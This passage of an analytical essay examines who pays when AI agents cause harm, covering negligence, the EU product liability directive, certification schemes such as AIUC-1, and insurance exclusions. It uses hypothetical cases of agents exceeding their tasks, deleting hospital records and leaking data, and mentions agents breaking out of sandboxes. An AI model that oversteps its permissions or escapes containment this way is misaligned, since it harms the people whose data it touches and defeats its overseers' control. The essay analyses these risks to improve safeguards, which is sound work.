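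Indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from third-party claims, make the vendor's position worse. Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend business customers against claims of intellectual property infringement, but not against claims over deleted or leaked records. Customers promise more in return. A vendor that uses AWS must cover AWS's losses from third-party claims over the vendor's use of the service, and the cap doesn't apply to that promise. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives OpenAI similar protection against claims related to the applications its customers build. If the patients sued everyone involved, the vendor might have to pay its suppliers' legal costs as well as its own. It could easily go bankrupt, and the hospital might not even collect its $200,000.

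Specific contract terms can also greatly affect who pays. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower, so a vendor should check whether the agent relies on a beta feature. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars customers from processing protected health information unless they have signed a healthcare addendum. A vendor that processed this information without signing would be in breach even if the agent made no mistake. OpenAI's agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, also prevents a contract from limiting damages for wilful injury. Neither exception is likely to help the customer after an ordinary configuration mistake.

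A hospital has more bargaining power than most buyers, so it could ask for a separate, higher liability cap for lost and leaked data, and for a clause stating who sets the agent's permissions and who checks them. But a small vendor can't pay a large claim from its own funds, so a higher cap may help only up to the limit of the vendor's insurance.

The caps bind only the parties that agreed to them. The patients and the scanning firm did not, so if they have a claim against the vendor, the model company or the host, they can sue for more than a year's fees.

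### Was anyone careless?

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The patient with the late diagnosis has the best claim, because negligence law covers nearly any activity that creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury.

The scanning firm would probably get nothing. A developer usually has no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress, a gap in the law that Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole". In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that lost income when a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove away their customers but did not damage their property. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents whose actions would be a serious wrong or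 a crime if a person did them. That would help the victim of a sales agent that commits fraud, but probably not the scanning firm, because the hospital's agent behaved more like a careless clerk.

The patients whose diagnoses leaked may do better under privacy law. Under California's medical confidentiality statute, patients whose information a healthcare provider negligently releases can each recover $1,000 without proving actual harm. For 20,000 patients that would be $20 million, far more than all the other losses in the case combined. But California courts have required proof that an unauthorised person viewed the information, and most recipients of a reminder email may never have opened the attachment.

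The vendor would probably first argue that other vendors also give scheduling agents broad accounts. That defence may not be enough under *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision. In March 1928, two tugs without radios were towing coal barges up the US east coast when they met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Other tugs on the same route had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it would have prevented the loss.

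The hospital case looks similar. An account restricted to the calendar might have taken the vendor a day to set up and would have kept the agent away from the treatment records. A jury could still hear evidence about common practice and find that the vendor was careful enough. Common practice counts for more when a defendant has fallen short of it. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that courts generally treat failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. The five-country guidance against giving agents broad access would therefore weaken the defense of both the vendor and the hospital. In many US states the medical profession's own customs largely set the standard for treatment, but a court would probably treat an agent's computer permissions as ordinary management rather than treatment.

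The vendor could also claim that nobody expected a scheduling agent to delete treatment records. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers a similar defence under English law for OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have known about the flaw its agents used, but publicity about the break-in may make later escapes foreseeable. By the end of 2026, any vendor should expect an agent to exceed its task occasionally.

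Of the four organisations, the vendor faces the greatest risk of liability because it chose the account and apparently never tested what the agent could do with it. The hospital approved the account, so it may owe the injured patient money, and its share of the blame would reduce what it recovers from the vendor. The model company would be at risk mainly if it knew that its model tended to make destructive changes and failed to warn customers. The host faces little risk unless its own systems failed.

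The patient also has to prove what happened, but the defendants hold the logs. Ramakrishnan proposes that a jury should be able to infer negligence without further evidence when a model has clearly malfunctioned. This seems right for an agent that was supposed to tidy a calendar and instead deleted medical records. The vendor could still defend itself with its test results, which it can produce much more easily than the patient can.

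### The EU's new rules on defective products

If the hospital were in Spain, the injured patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An agent the hospital installed in November 2026 would stay under the old directive, which did not clearly cover software.

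A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, its effect on connected products, and whether it can keep learning after sale. It must also consider any relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The UK Human Rights Blog calls this "qualified strict liability", because deciding whether a product is defective reintroduces some of the questions asked in negligence. A court would still have to decide how much separation people are entitled to expect between an appointment agent and their medical records.

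The directive helps the patient most with proof. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

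If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, but an agent deleting medical records while tidying a calendar looks like an obvious malfunction.

She could sue the vendor as maker of the agent, and perhaps the model company as maker of a defective component. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either, which matters if the vendor is bankrupt. The model company can avoid liability by showing that the defect lay in the vendor's design, which seems likely here. No contract can reduce what either company owes her.

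The other victims would get little from the directive. It compensates only natural persons, so the hospital and the scanning firm have no claim. It covers lost data, but not data used for professional purposes, which includes a hospital's records about its patients. A privacy breach alone does not qualify. Any of the 20,000 patients could claim for a medically recognised psychological illness, but not for ordinary worry. The same applies to the job applicants whose details the recruitment agent leaked. They would have to use EU data protection law, which compensates distress if the victim can prove it and show that somebody broke the rules.

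The Commission proposed a separate directive to ease the burden of proof in negligence claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The UK's equivalent 1987 Act does not cover software, though the Law Commission's review may consider the question, according to the UK Human Rights Blog.

### Should escape alone be enough?

Some scholars want developers to pay whenever a dangerous system escapes their control, with no need to prove negligence or a defect. The idea goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a mill owner's reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine in 1860. Rylands, the mill owner, had to pay even though he did not know that the old shafts the water went through led to the mine. In 1866, Judge Blackburn stated the rule that a person who keeps "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" on his land does so at his own peril.

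US law has a similar rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger, where the person who creates the danger pays even after taking reasonable precautions. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, points out that AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. A victim can then hardly be expected to prove which precaution they should have taken. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds that some activities stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Strict liability would also give a company a reason to do less of a risky activity, whereas negligence law mostly concerns how carefully the company did it.

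Existing law may not extend that far. English courts have narrowed the *Rylands* rule to isolated escapes from land where the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm. The rule may be widening again. According to the New Law Journal, the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held in a case about petrol leaking from a filling station that the activity need not be unusual if it is "specialised and dangerous". It also suggested that the rule might cover personal injury. Privy Council judgments are persuasive in England but do not usually bind its courts. In the United States, the most recent restatement of tort law, an influential summary, excludes any activity in common use from its equivalent rule. Ramakrishnan expects many more developers to build models with dangerous abilities, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

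Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it might stop the model from answering such questions, even though most people who ask have good reasons. Supporters reply that governments could subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's incentive to block a particular answer. Another objection is that victims who don't have to prove fault have less reason to investigate a company's precautions, and such investigations have sometimes led to regulation.

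These objections are convincing for ordinary products, including the scheduling agent. Managing a calendar is not abnormally dangerous, and the agent didn't escape, since the hospital had let it in. The objections are much weaker for a laboratory that tests hundreds of agents for their hacking ability with the safeguards off. Few companies run such tests, even a good barrier doesn't remove the danger, and the likely victims have no say. A strict rule limited to these tests would not affect public products.

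The UK Human Rights Blog doubts that English courts will create such a rule, because most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. A legislature could still create the rule, which would compensate victims directly, unlike California's public nuisance claim.

### The same night with a certified minimum

Suppose the law requires an independent certificate before anyone sells an agent to a hospital. The assessor must confirm that the agent's account can open only the data its task needs, and that the agent can't delete or send more than 50 records an hour without a person's approval. A tester with the agent's permissions must also have tried to get past both limits.

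The agent makes the same mistake, but this time it can't open the treatment records. It deletes 50 appointments, stops and alerts the hospital. The staff restore the bookings the next morning for a few hundred dollars. The email can contain at most 50 names and appointment times, with no diagnoses. Nearly everyone is better off. The scanning firm gains the most compared with what it was legally entitled to, because it had no good claim for its lost income.

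The cancer patient could still be harmed if her scan were among the 50 deleted appointments and the staff overlooked it when they restored the rest. Her legal position would then depend on whether the vendor had met the minimum standards.

| | If the vendor met the minimum | If the vendor missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Injured patient | Negligence is harder to prove against the vendor; an EU product claim remains possible | A presumption of negligence in California, and of a defect in the EU, if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm |
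| Patients whose details leaked | At most 50 people, with no diagnoses exposed | Fault is easier to prove in a privacy claim |
| Hospital | A small loss, and evidence that it chose its vendor carefully | A clear breach if the contract required the certificate, but the liability cap still applies |
| Scanning firm | Few empty appointments | Probably still no claim for lost income |
| Vendor | Good evidence of care | Little room to argue about what was reasonable |
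| Model company and host | Little change | A stronger argument that the vendor was to blame |

The certificate would help the vendor show that it had taken care, but the patient could challenge it. She might show that the assessor had tested an older version, that the vendor had since raised the limit to 5,000 records, or that the vendor knew about similar deletions at another hospital. A jury could also decide that 50 records was too many for a cancer ward. Under the EU directive, a product can pass every required test and still be defective. The vendor has a complete defence only if following the legal requirement caused the defect.

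A legal safe harbour would prevent some or all of those arguments. Ohio passed one for data breaches in 2018, under which a company can defeat certain negligence claims by proving that its cybersecurity programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as FedRAMP or NIST's SP 800-53. Such a law gives companies a good reason to adopt a framework they might otherwise ignore, and small vendors can learn in advance what is enough.

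A safe harbour for agents on Ohio's model could protect the wrong conduct. The usual isolation controls did not stop the permits office's leak. If the law protected every vendor that had those controls, victims could lose their claims over a danger that no assessor had examined. Such a law would also prevent a court from asking, as Learned Hand did, whether the whole industry had lagged. Vendors would have little reason to adopt a better barrier until the legislature or the standards body updated the list.

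The law can reward vendors for meeting a standard without giving them a full safe harbour. Connecticut's 2021 law protects companies with recognised cybersecurity programmes from punitive damages only, so victims can still recover their actual losses. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer that would impose strict liability for harm caused by AI that a dedicated agency has not certified as safe. People harmed by certified systems would have to prove negligence. Scherer's approach seems better than a full safe harbour, because the vendor benefits from certification and the patient keeps her right to sue. The protection should cover only what the assessor tested, and it should lapse if the vendor changes the model or widens the agent's permissions without a new test.

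## Private certificates and insurance

A small vendor can pay a large claim only if it has insurance, so the wording of its policies may determine whether the hospital and its patients receive any money. Insurers can also require safeguards before they provide cover, which lets them set a minimum standard without legislation. In 2026, though, many insurers were still deciding whether to cover AI at all.

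### The new exclusions

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid AI-related claims that fitted the existing wording. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Such policies may hold more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), cited by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures agents, led the report. AIUC profits if companies buy specialist cover, so the figure deserves some caution. Insurers had a similar problem twenty years ago, when ordinary property and liability policies turned out to cover hacking losses that nobody had priced (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

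In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, sets out what each form removes:

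| Form | Policy it changes | Cover it removes, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including code. This definition covers the language model inside almost any agent. The words "arising out of" are also broad. In *What construction companies should know*, the broker Gallagher warns that the main exclusion may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. If the hospital's vendor had CG 40 47 in its policy, the insurer could refuse to pay the patient whose cancer was diagnosed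 late, even though a person at the vendor had given the agent far too much access.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. The exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". A company could therefore lose cover because one of its suppliers used AI. The hospital would most naturally seek its $1.5 million under cover for professional mistakes, one of the types the exclusion applies to.

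Under exclusions like these, a vendor with a tested containment barrier loses the same cover as one with none. In theory, a company that has to pay for its own accidents will try harder to prevent them, but this incentive is weaker for a small vendor that a big claim would bankrupt anyway.

Nobody knows yet how many policies contain the new wording. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up selling replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. By July 2026 insurers were filing with state regulators for permission to use them, but *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects actual use to become clear only as policies come up for renewal. The lawyer also said there was no leading court case on how to read the exclusions.

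Other insurers, such as CFC, are adding wording to their policies that expressly covers AI. Companies can also buy separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Those limits would more than cover the hospital's losses. But Testudo's product, as Big “I” described it before launch, would not be open to vendors that sell AI as a service or customise a model for a particular application, so the hospital's vendor could not buy it.

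### Does a cyber policy cover the company's own agent?

Cyber insurance is a separate policy that covers losses such as the cost of restoring systems, notifying customers and lost business after an attack. The difficulty is with the events that trigger payment. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) explains that cover often depends on defined terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", and a loss that an agent causes with valid credentials may fit neither. Maschke, Nelson and Simek argue in *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* that AI exclusions are not yet the issue in these policies.

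An insurer might treat the hospital's two losses differently. Sending 20,000 diagnoses to the wrong people is a data breach, which most cyber policies recognise whatever caused it. Coverage for the 3,000 deleted treatment records is less certain, because no attacker was involved and the hospital had approved the agent's account. Some policies cover accidental system failures as well as attacks, so the result would depend on how the hospital's policy defines a system failure.

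The agent incidents of summer 2026 prompted insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley to review this wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story from late August. They were mostly clarifying how existing terms apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and says the policy still covers losses when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

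That is reassuring for a company attacked by somebody else's agent, since an intrusion looks much the same to the victim whoever carries it out. It is less reassuring for the agent's owner, because some insurers may decide that an agent which works as designed but makes an expensive decision has not caused a cyber event. Claims Journal also reports talk of exclusions for when one model contributes to losses at many companies.

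Insurers also reduce their exposure by limiting payments. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that QBE has capped payments for "LLMjacking", in which criminals break into a company's language model to avoid paying for their own. A $5 million policy would pay about $250,000 for it, or 5%. Beazley drafted limits on AI losses linked to regulatory breaches but said it had not put them into any active policy. These narrow clauses confirm that AI losses are covered up to a point, but brokers worry that insurers will extend them to other AI risks.

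Insurers have also started to ask about containment. After the Hugging Face break-in, Acrisure London Wholesale told brokers to raise AI governance with their clients before renewal, according to Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance*. It worried about whether any company's environment could contain an AI system as its abilities grow. Insurance Business' *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* lists what insurers are watching, including whether agents operate under least privilege and whether safeguards apply before they act. These are sensible questions, but a company can answer them accurately only if it understands its own agents. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one business in five reported mature governance of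 autonomous agents.

### What AIUC-1 asks for

In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certificate that an insurer can use in place of a form. It has more than 50 controls for companies that sell agents, covering security, reliability, privacy and other topics.

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several controls that bear directly on containment, including safeguards that stop agents from acting beyond their "intended scope and authorized privileges", access controls for users and administrators, and limits on output to prevent leaks. Companies must also use encryption, access controls and authorization to protect the environment where the model runs. For tool calls, the requests through which an agent operates other software, they need technical controls against unauthorised actions and access to restricted information. CompliancePoint says outside experts must test those controls at least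 every three months.

The rules on tool calls improve on most of the older cloud certificates because they assume the agent already has working credentials. But none of these requirements mentions a sandbox, a virtual machine or an egress list. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, describes the central control as restricting an agent to access and actions "consistent with operational context and declared objectives". The seller declares those objectives, and their wording can determine whether an action complies. For example, exporting 60,000 applicants' details is a clear breach if the declared objective of the permits office's agent is to "answer questions about individual applications", but it might comply if the objective is to "share application data with contractors".

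The seller also has a lot of freedom over scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller chooses which of its agents to certify and with which tools, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Buyers should also ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

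AIUC-1 is gaining customers and industry support. The coding-agent company Cursor has listed the certificate since August, alongside SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 (ConductAtlas, *Cursor Security Practices*, 2026). In November the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn one (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, now lets certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry (Lagonsin, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, 2026). A city buyer could well see the mark there before any government publishes a comparable standard for agents.

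AIUC has issued an insurance policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the model), and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The permits office also faces the risk of data leaks. Earning the certificate does not automatically give a company a policy, so a buyer who wants both should ask for both.

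### One firm in several roles

AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In the process the Cloud Security Alliance describes, AIUC's team also helps a company fix its gaps and then tests the result. Separate firms review the company's policies and records. Schellman was the first of these, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same service. But AIUC accredits the auditors, and the company seeking certification chooses and pays its auditor.

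Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business.

The reply is partly convincing, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. If the insurers behind a policy pay most of the claims, AIUC mainly risks its reputation and future commissions. It risks even less on a company that buys only the certificate. AIUC also earns certification income right away, while serious claims may take years to arrive. The traditional insurers have more money at stake and are in a better position to insist on demanding tests.

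AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist points to good precedents for insurers setting safety standards. In Fortune (2025), he notes that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. Insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. But Underwriters Laboratories tested lamps and wiring and did not sell fire insurance. AIUC could move closer to that model by having another organization run its technical tests.

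In a partnership announced in October, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the body behind SOC 2, is working with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership might help because the institute can bring professional rules for auditors, but it would not by itself separate the tests from the sale of insurance. The most persuasive evidence would be a comparison of the losses caused by certified agents and by similar uncertified ones, but AIUC-1 is too new for that.

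### A vendor's proposal

On 30 July 2026, Docker published a different kind of private standard with Snyk, which sells tools for finding software flaws, and Keycard, which sells identity controls for agents. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) describes their Agent Baseline as a draft of 35 controls meant to achieve six outcomes: a company knows what agents it has, constrains them, authorises their important actions, observes them, tests them in the setting where they will work, and can stop them.

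It describes isolation much more concretely than any of the AIUC-1 controls above. The agent runs in an isolated environment, and the network blocks every destination the company has not approved. For each task, the agent gets short-lived access to only the database records that task needs, rather than a standing password. If it hands work to another agent, the second agent can't receive wider permissions than the first had.

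| | AIUC-1 | Agent Baseline draft |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | AIUC, which sells insurance for agents | Docker, Snyk and Keycard, which sell security products |
| Isolation | Protect the environment where the model runs | Isolated environment; network refuses unapproved destinations |
| Permissions | Keep actions within declared objectives and privileges | Short-lived permission for each task, limited to the records it needs |
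| Testing | Outside experts test tool calls at least every three months | The company tests the agent in its actual configuration |
| Proof for a buyer | Certificate, audit report and quarterly results | The company's own evidence |

The limit on records would have stopped the permits office's leak, but the network rule would not have, because the data went to an approved service.

Docker has an interest in this advice because it sells the sandboxes and a product for controlling what agents can reach. Much of the advice still matches what the cyber agencies recommend, but a buyer who copies the controls into a tender should accept any product that achieves the same result. The draft was open for comment until 30 September, and its sponsors asked for evidence that a control is ineffective or too burdensome. They were right to ask, but companies that already sell the control may not be the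 best judges of that evidence.

### How a premium could reward isolation

An insurer can put a price on a weak barrier, which neither a certificate nor a vendor's proposal can do alone. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The insurer can expect to pay 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year. If better isolation cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected cost falls to $25,000, a saving of $75,000.

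The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. If those add 40%, the company would pay $140,000 without the isolation and $35,000 with it. Isolation would save it $105,000 a year, so it would easily be worth buying at $60,000 a year, including an assessor's fee. The insurer wouldn't need to tell the company how to build the barrier.

By the same arithmetic, small vendors would save too little to justify isolation. A vendor that buys only $500,000 of cover would pay $14,000 without isolation and $3,500 with it, and the $10,500 saved would not pay for the assessment, let alone the barrier. Yet small vendors are the most likely to go bankrupt after a big loss, so their victims need the isolation most. Insurers could deal with this by refusing to cover an agent that lacks a few basic safeguards, whatever the premium.

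The insurer also has to find out that a well-isolated customer's annual chance of a loss is 0.5% and not 2%. If it has 100 such customers, the probability that none of them has a loss in a given year is 61% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one. Several years of claims would separate the two rates, but the agents would have changed greatly by then. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents would handle tasks about 500 times as long after three years.

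They therefore want insurers to price agents partly on test results, much as cyber insurers can use penetration tests. An attempt to move dummy records past the barrier would give an underwriter useful evidence within a day, but not a probability of loss. Insurers would first have to show that agents with better scores have fewer claims, and they could do that much faster if they pooled their data, as the report recommends.

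### One flaw, 200 claims

The calculation so far assumes that losses at different companies are independent. Suppose the insurer sells the $140,000 policy to 200 companies. It collects $28 million and expects four losses a year, which cost $20 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than ten in one year is only about 1 in 400, so an insurer that could pay $50 million would almost always be able to cover its claims.

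Now suppose all 200 agents run on the same model, and the 2% is the chance that a flaw in that model affects all of them. The average cost is still $20 million a year. But in 49 years out of 50 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion, almost 36 years of premiums. An insurer that charged a premium adequate for independent losses would go bankrupt in that year and leave most of its customers unpaid.

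Real agents fall between these extremes, but probably too close to the bad one. Three model companies supply more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A failure at a cloud host or in popular sandbox software could also affect many customers.

Good isolation is worth even more to an insurer in this situation, as long as the barriers don't all share a flaw. If a faulty model made every agent delete whatever it could reach, limits on each agent might reduce the average loss from $5 million to $100,000. The insurer would then owe $20 million instead of $1 billion. But if all 200 companies rented the same sandbox and the flaw was in the sandbox, the limits might fail at every company at once. A certificate that steered every vendor to one trusted product could therefore increase the insurer's losses in its worst year, even if it made each vendor safer. Insurers should record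 which model, host and sandbox each customer uses, as well as whether it has a barrier.

Insurers can also refuse the risk, and Trout and colleagues recommend that they exclude shared losses they can't yet insure, such as those from a failure at the company that supplies the model. This protects the insurer's ability to pay other claims, but it leaves 200 customers without cover for the event most likely to hurt all of them. For the most extreme losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers, bonds that pass the risk to investors, and government support.

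After the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the cost. AIUC's report describes a scenario, rather than a forecast, in which an AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. A government that offered similar support for AI losses would have a good reason to require proper containment in return, because taxpayers would otherwise be paying for other people's weak barriers.

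### What cyber insurance achieved

People in computer security have long hoped that insurers would act as regulators. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* examined early policies and found that insurers refused to pay for losses caused by a failure to make back-ups. The three policies it compared excluded losses where a company had not taken reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade its security. Insurers could also tie a company's premium to its spending on security. The back-up condition is easy to check, but insurers and companies can disagree about what counts as "reasonable steps", just as they can about "appropriate isolation".

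Theory supports this hope only under certain conditions. An insured company might become less careful because someone else will pay for its losses. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves that insurance leads a customer to invest more in protection if certain conditions hold, and interprets them as requiring an insurer that understands better than its customer how the customer's actions change the risk. Few insurers could currently claim to understand the risks of agents that well. *A Bonus-Malus Framework for Cyber Risk Insurance and Optimal Cybersecurity Provisioning* (2021) models premiums that reward precautions such as two-factor authentication, like a no-claims discount for drivers. But its model leaves out systemic risk, so it doesn't cover the case of the 200 companies that share a flaw.

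The best practical test is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Many insurers made it a condition of cover after a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020 and 2021. It was a good choice. Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that it reduced the risk of a compromised account by more than 99%. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared security questionnaires with claims that year and found a much smaller benefit for whole companies. Those that used multi-factor authentication broadly were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, and it worked well only if it protected every important route in. Agents also have routes that are easy to leave unprotected, including any approved website that accepts uploads.

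It is harder to tell whether the insurers' demand reduced losses overall. Claims on American cyber policies fell from about two-thirds of premiums in 2021 to under half in 2022. But cyber insurance prices had more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, and doubling prices would halve that ratio even if claims stayed the same. Ransomware payments also dropped in 2022, but reached a record in 2023. Insurers probably sped up the adoption of a useful safeguard, but the overall figures can't show how much damage that prevented, because attackers, prices and customers were all changing at once.

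Insurers also relied heavily on what customers told them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication more widely than it did, and the company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover should make other customers more honest. But Travelers discovered the gap only after the attack, and when an insurer cancels a policy, anyone the policyholder has harmed may also go unpaid. For agents, testing the barrier before cover begins would be much better.

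The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Part of the reason is that an insurer that asks for proof can lose business to a competitor with a shorter form. Big "I" reported that Testudo's AI policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Insuring without such audits may suit a company with a simple chatbot, but it is a poor way to find out what an agent can do with a hospital's records.

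Old requirements may also be the wrong ones for agents. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) includes a figure from Erin Kenneally that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company wants to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, and the percentage depends heavily on whether incidents include cases like a chatbot libelling someone, which a stronger login can't prevent. Still, the basic point fits the permits office's leak, where the agent had logged in properly.

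Insurers seem most useful for spreading safeguards that engineers already trust and underwriters can check cheaply, such as a list of permitted addresses or a cap on exported records. Laboratories and security researchers should work out how to contain a model that can find new flaws in its own sandbox, and insurers have no claims history for that problem.

Insurers also have no influence over a company that doesn't need them. A frontier developer with billions of dollars can pay most claims itself, so insurers' conditions may have the least effect on the laboratories that run the most dangerous tests. A legislature could make cover compulsory, as most US states do for drivers, but it would then need insurers willing to sell the policies, and many are becoming less willing to.

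## How the cases compare, and how to write a requirement that lasts

Like insurance, the other ways of setting a minimum standard leave gaps.

| Case | Who writes the requirement | What it separates | Who checks | How often | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Nobody yet; a judge or a settlement might | Nothing specified | A judge, after the harm | Once | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and a court order |
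| Official guidance | Cyber agencies and research institutes | Agents from logs, excess permissions and, where possible, networks | Usually nobody | When the agencies revise it | Nothing directly |
| FedRAMP | NIST and FedRAMP, with blanks for the provider to fill in | A cloud service from outside networks, and processes from one another | A recognised outside assessor | Continuous monitoring and regular assessments | Loss of the certificate |
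| GSA's AI clause | GSA | Government data from companies that don't need it for the contract | The agency, if it has the staff | No fixed interval; sellers report weakened guardrails within seven days | Suspension or termination, and removal costs of up to 25% of the order |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Legislators in general terms, standards bodies in detail | Nothing specific so far | Mostly the seller | Before sale and after a substantial change | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
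| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the Commission | A model's parameters from the outside world | The AI Office | Developers reconsider their reports at least every six months | Fines on the same scale if the developer has broken the Act |
| US state frontier laws | Each developer | Whatever the developer promises | Attorneys general, and a yearly auditor in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly review by the developer | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
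| Liability law | Courts, case by case | Whatever reasonable care or product safety demanded | A court, after the harm | With each claim | Compensation, which contracts often cap for the buyer |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An agent from actions outside its declared objectives | AIUC and outside auditors | Tests every three months, audit every year | Loss of the certificate |
| Insurance | Insurers | Whatever the policy requires | The insurer, before cover or after a claim | Usually at each renewal | A refused claim or a cancelled policy |

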